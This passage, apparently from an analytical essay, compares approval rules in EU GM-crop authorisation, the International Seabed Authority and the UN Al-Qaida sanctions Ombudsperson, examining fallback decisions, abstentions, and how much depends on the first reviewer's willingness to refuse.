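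CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* describes the Commission as obliged to follow EFSA's advice and approve the crop after a second "no opinion". The EU's general rules allow the Commission to adopt its draft at that point but don't require it to. In practice, the Commission would struggle to refuse a product that its own scientific agency had found safe.

The Greens/EFA group complained that the European Commission kept authorising crops that Parliament and, in numerous votes, a majority of governments had opposed. Jean-Claude Juncker promised to review the procedure when he became Commission president. The Commission also objected to having to decide "systematically without the support of a qualified majority", and noted that the same had happened with the weedkiller glyphosate in 2016.

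However, the EU reaches decisions on GM crops only because of the fallback. If authorisation had needed a qualified majority of states, none would have passed under the 2003 regulation in the years the review covers, whatever EFSA found. States can also suspend an authorised product if scientific evidence shows a serious risk. Since 2015 a government has been able to ban growing an authorised crop on its territory, which makes being outvoted easier to accept, as the Stockholm Convention's opt-outs do.

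Abstentions are part of the problem because they let a government avoid offending either farmers or environmentalists and blame the Commission for the outcome. The Commission's proposal would have ignored abstentions in the appeal committee and published how each state voted. In the GHB119 vote, the fifteen opponents would then have made up 55.6% of the 27 states counted, just over the threshold, but to reject the cotton they would still have had to represent enough of the population.

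### Who has to act, and who really decides

| | First recommendation | To refuse after a favourable recommendation | If states do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | Commission of 41 experts | Two thirds of those voting and a majority in every chamber | Plan passes, normally after 60 days |
| Al-Qaida list | One Ombudsperson | All fifteen members, or referral to the Security Council | Name comes off after 60 days |
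| EU crops | EFSA, then the Commission's draft | 55% of states with 65% of the population | The Commission decides |

In all three procedures, opponents have to organise a majority while supporters can wait. If EU states deadlock, an identifiable body still has to take the decision and answer for it. But at the Seabed Authority, a plan can pass because a deadline has expired, without anyone having to defend it.

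The first reviewer's mistakes are mostly final. If the reviewer recommends a share *a* of the unsafe applications it receives, and the states reject a share *b* of those, the share of unsafe applications that pass is *a*(1 − *b*). If a seabed-style commission recommended 10% and the Council rejected a quarter of those, as in the calculation above, 7.5% would pass. The three bodies' records suggest that *b* is usually close to zero, so about 10% would pass.

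A body with this kind of rule therefore needs a first reviewer who is willing to refuse. The Ombudsperson refused in 31 of 102 cases, which is fairly good evidence of that willingness. There is no comparable count for the Seabed Commission, and it must recommend approval of an extension once a contractor meets the conditions. If the antibiotics model needed a favourable recommendation from a technical panel, the panel's test would matter more than the voting rule. An institute could easily pass a test of whether it had "acted in good faith" even if its model were dangerous.

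Governments that can't block an approval also have more reason to fight over who the reviewers are. The Seabed Council elects the Commission's experts from member states' nominees. The treaty sets the Commission's size at fifteen but lets the Council enlarge it, and the Council has expanded it to 41. In February 2020 the Council appointed a facilitator to seek agreement on how to elect the experts, but its members still had no compromise by December 2021.
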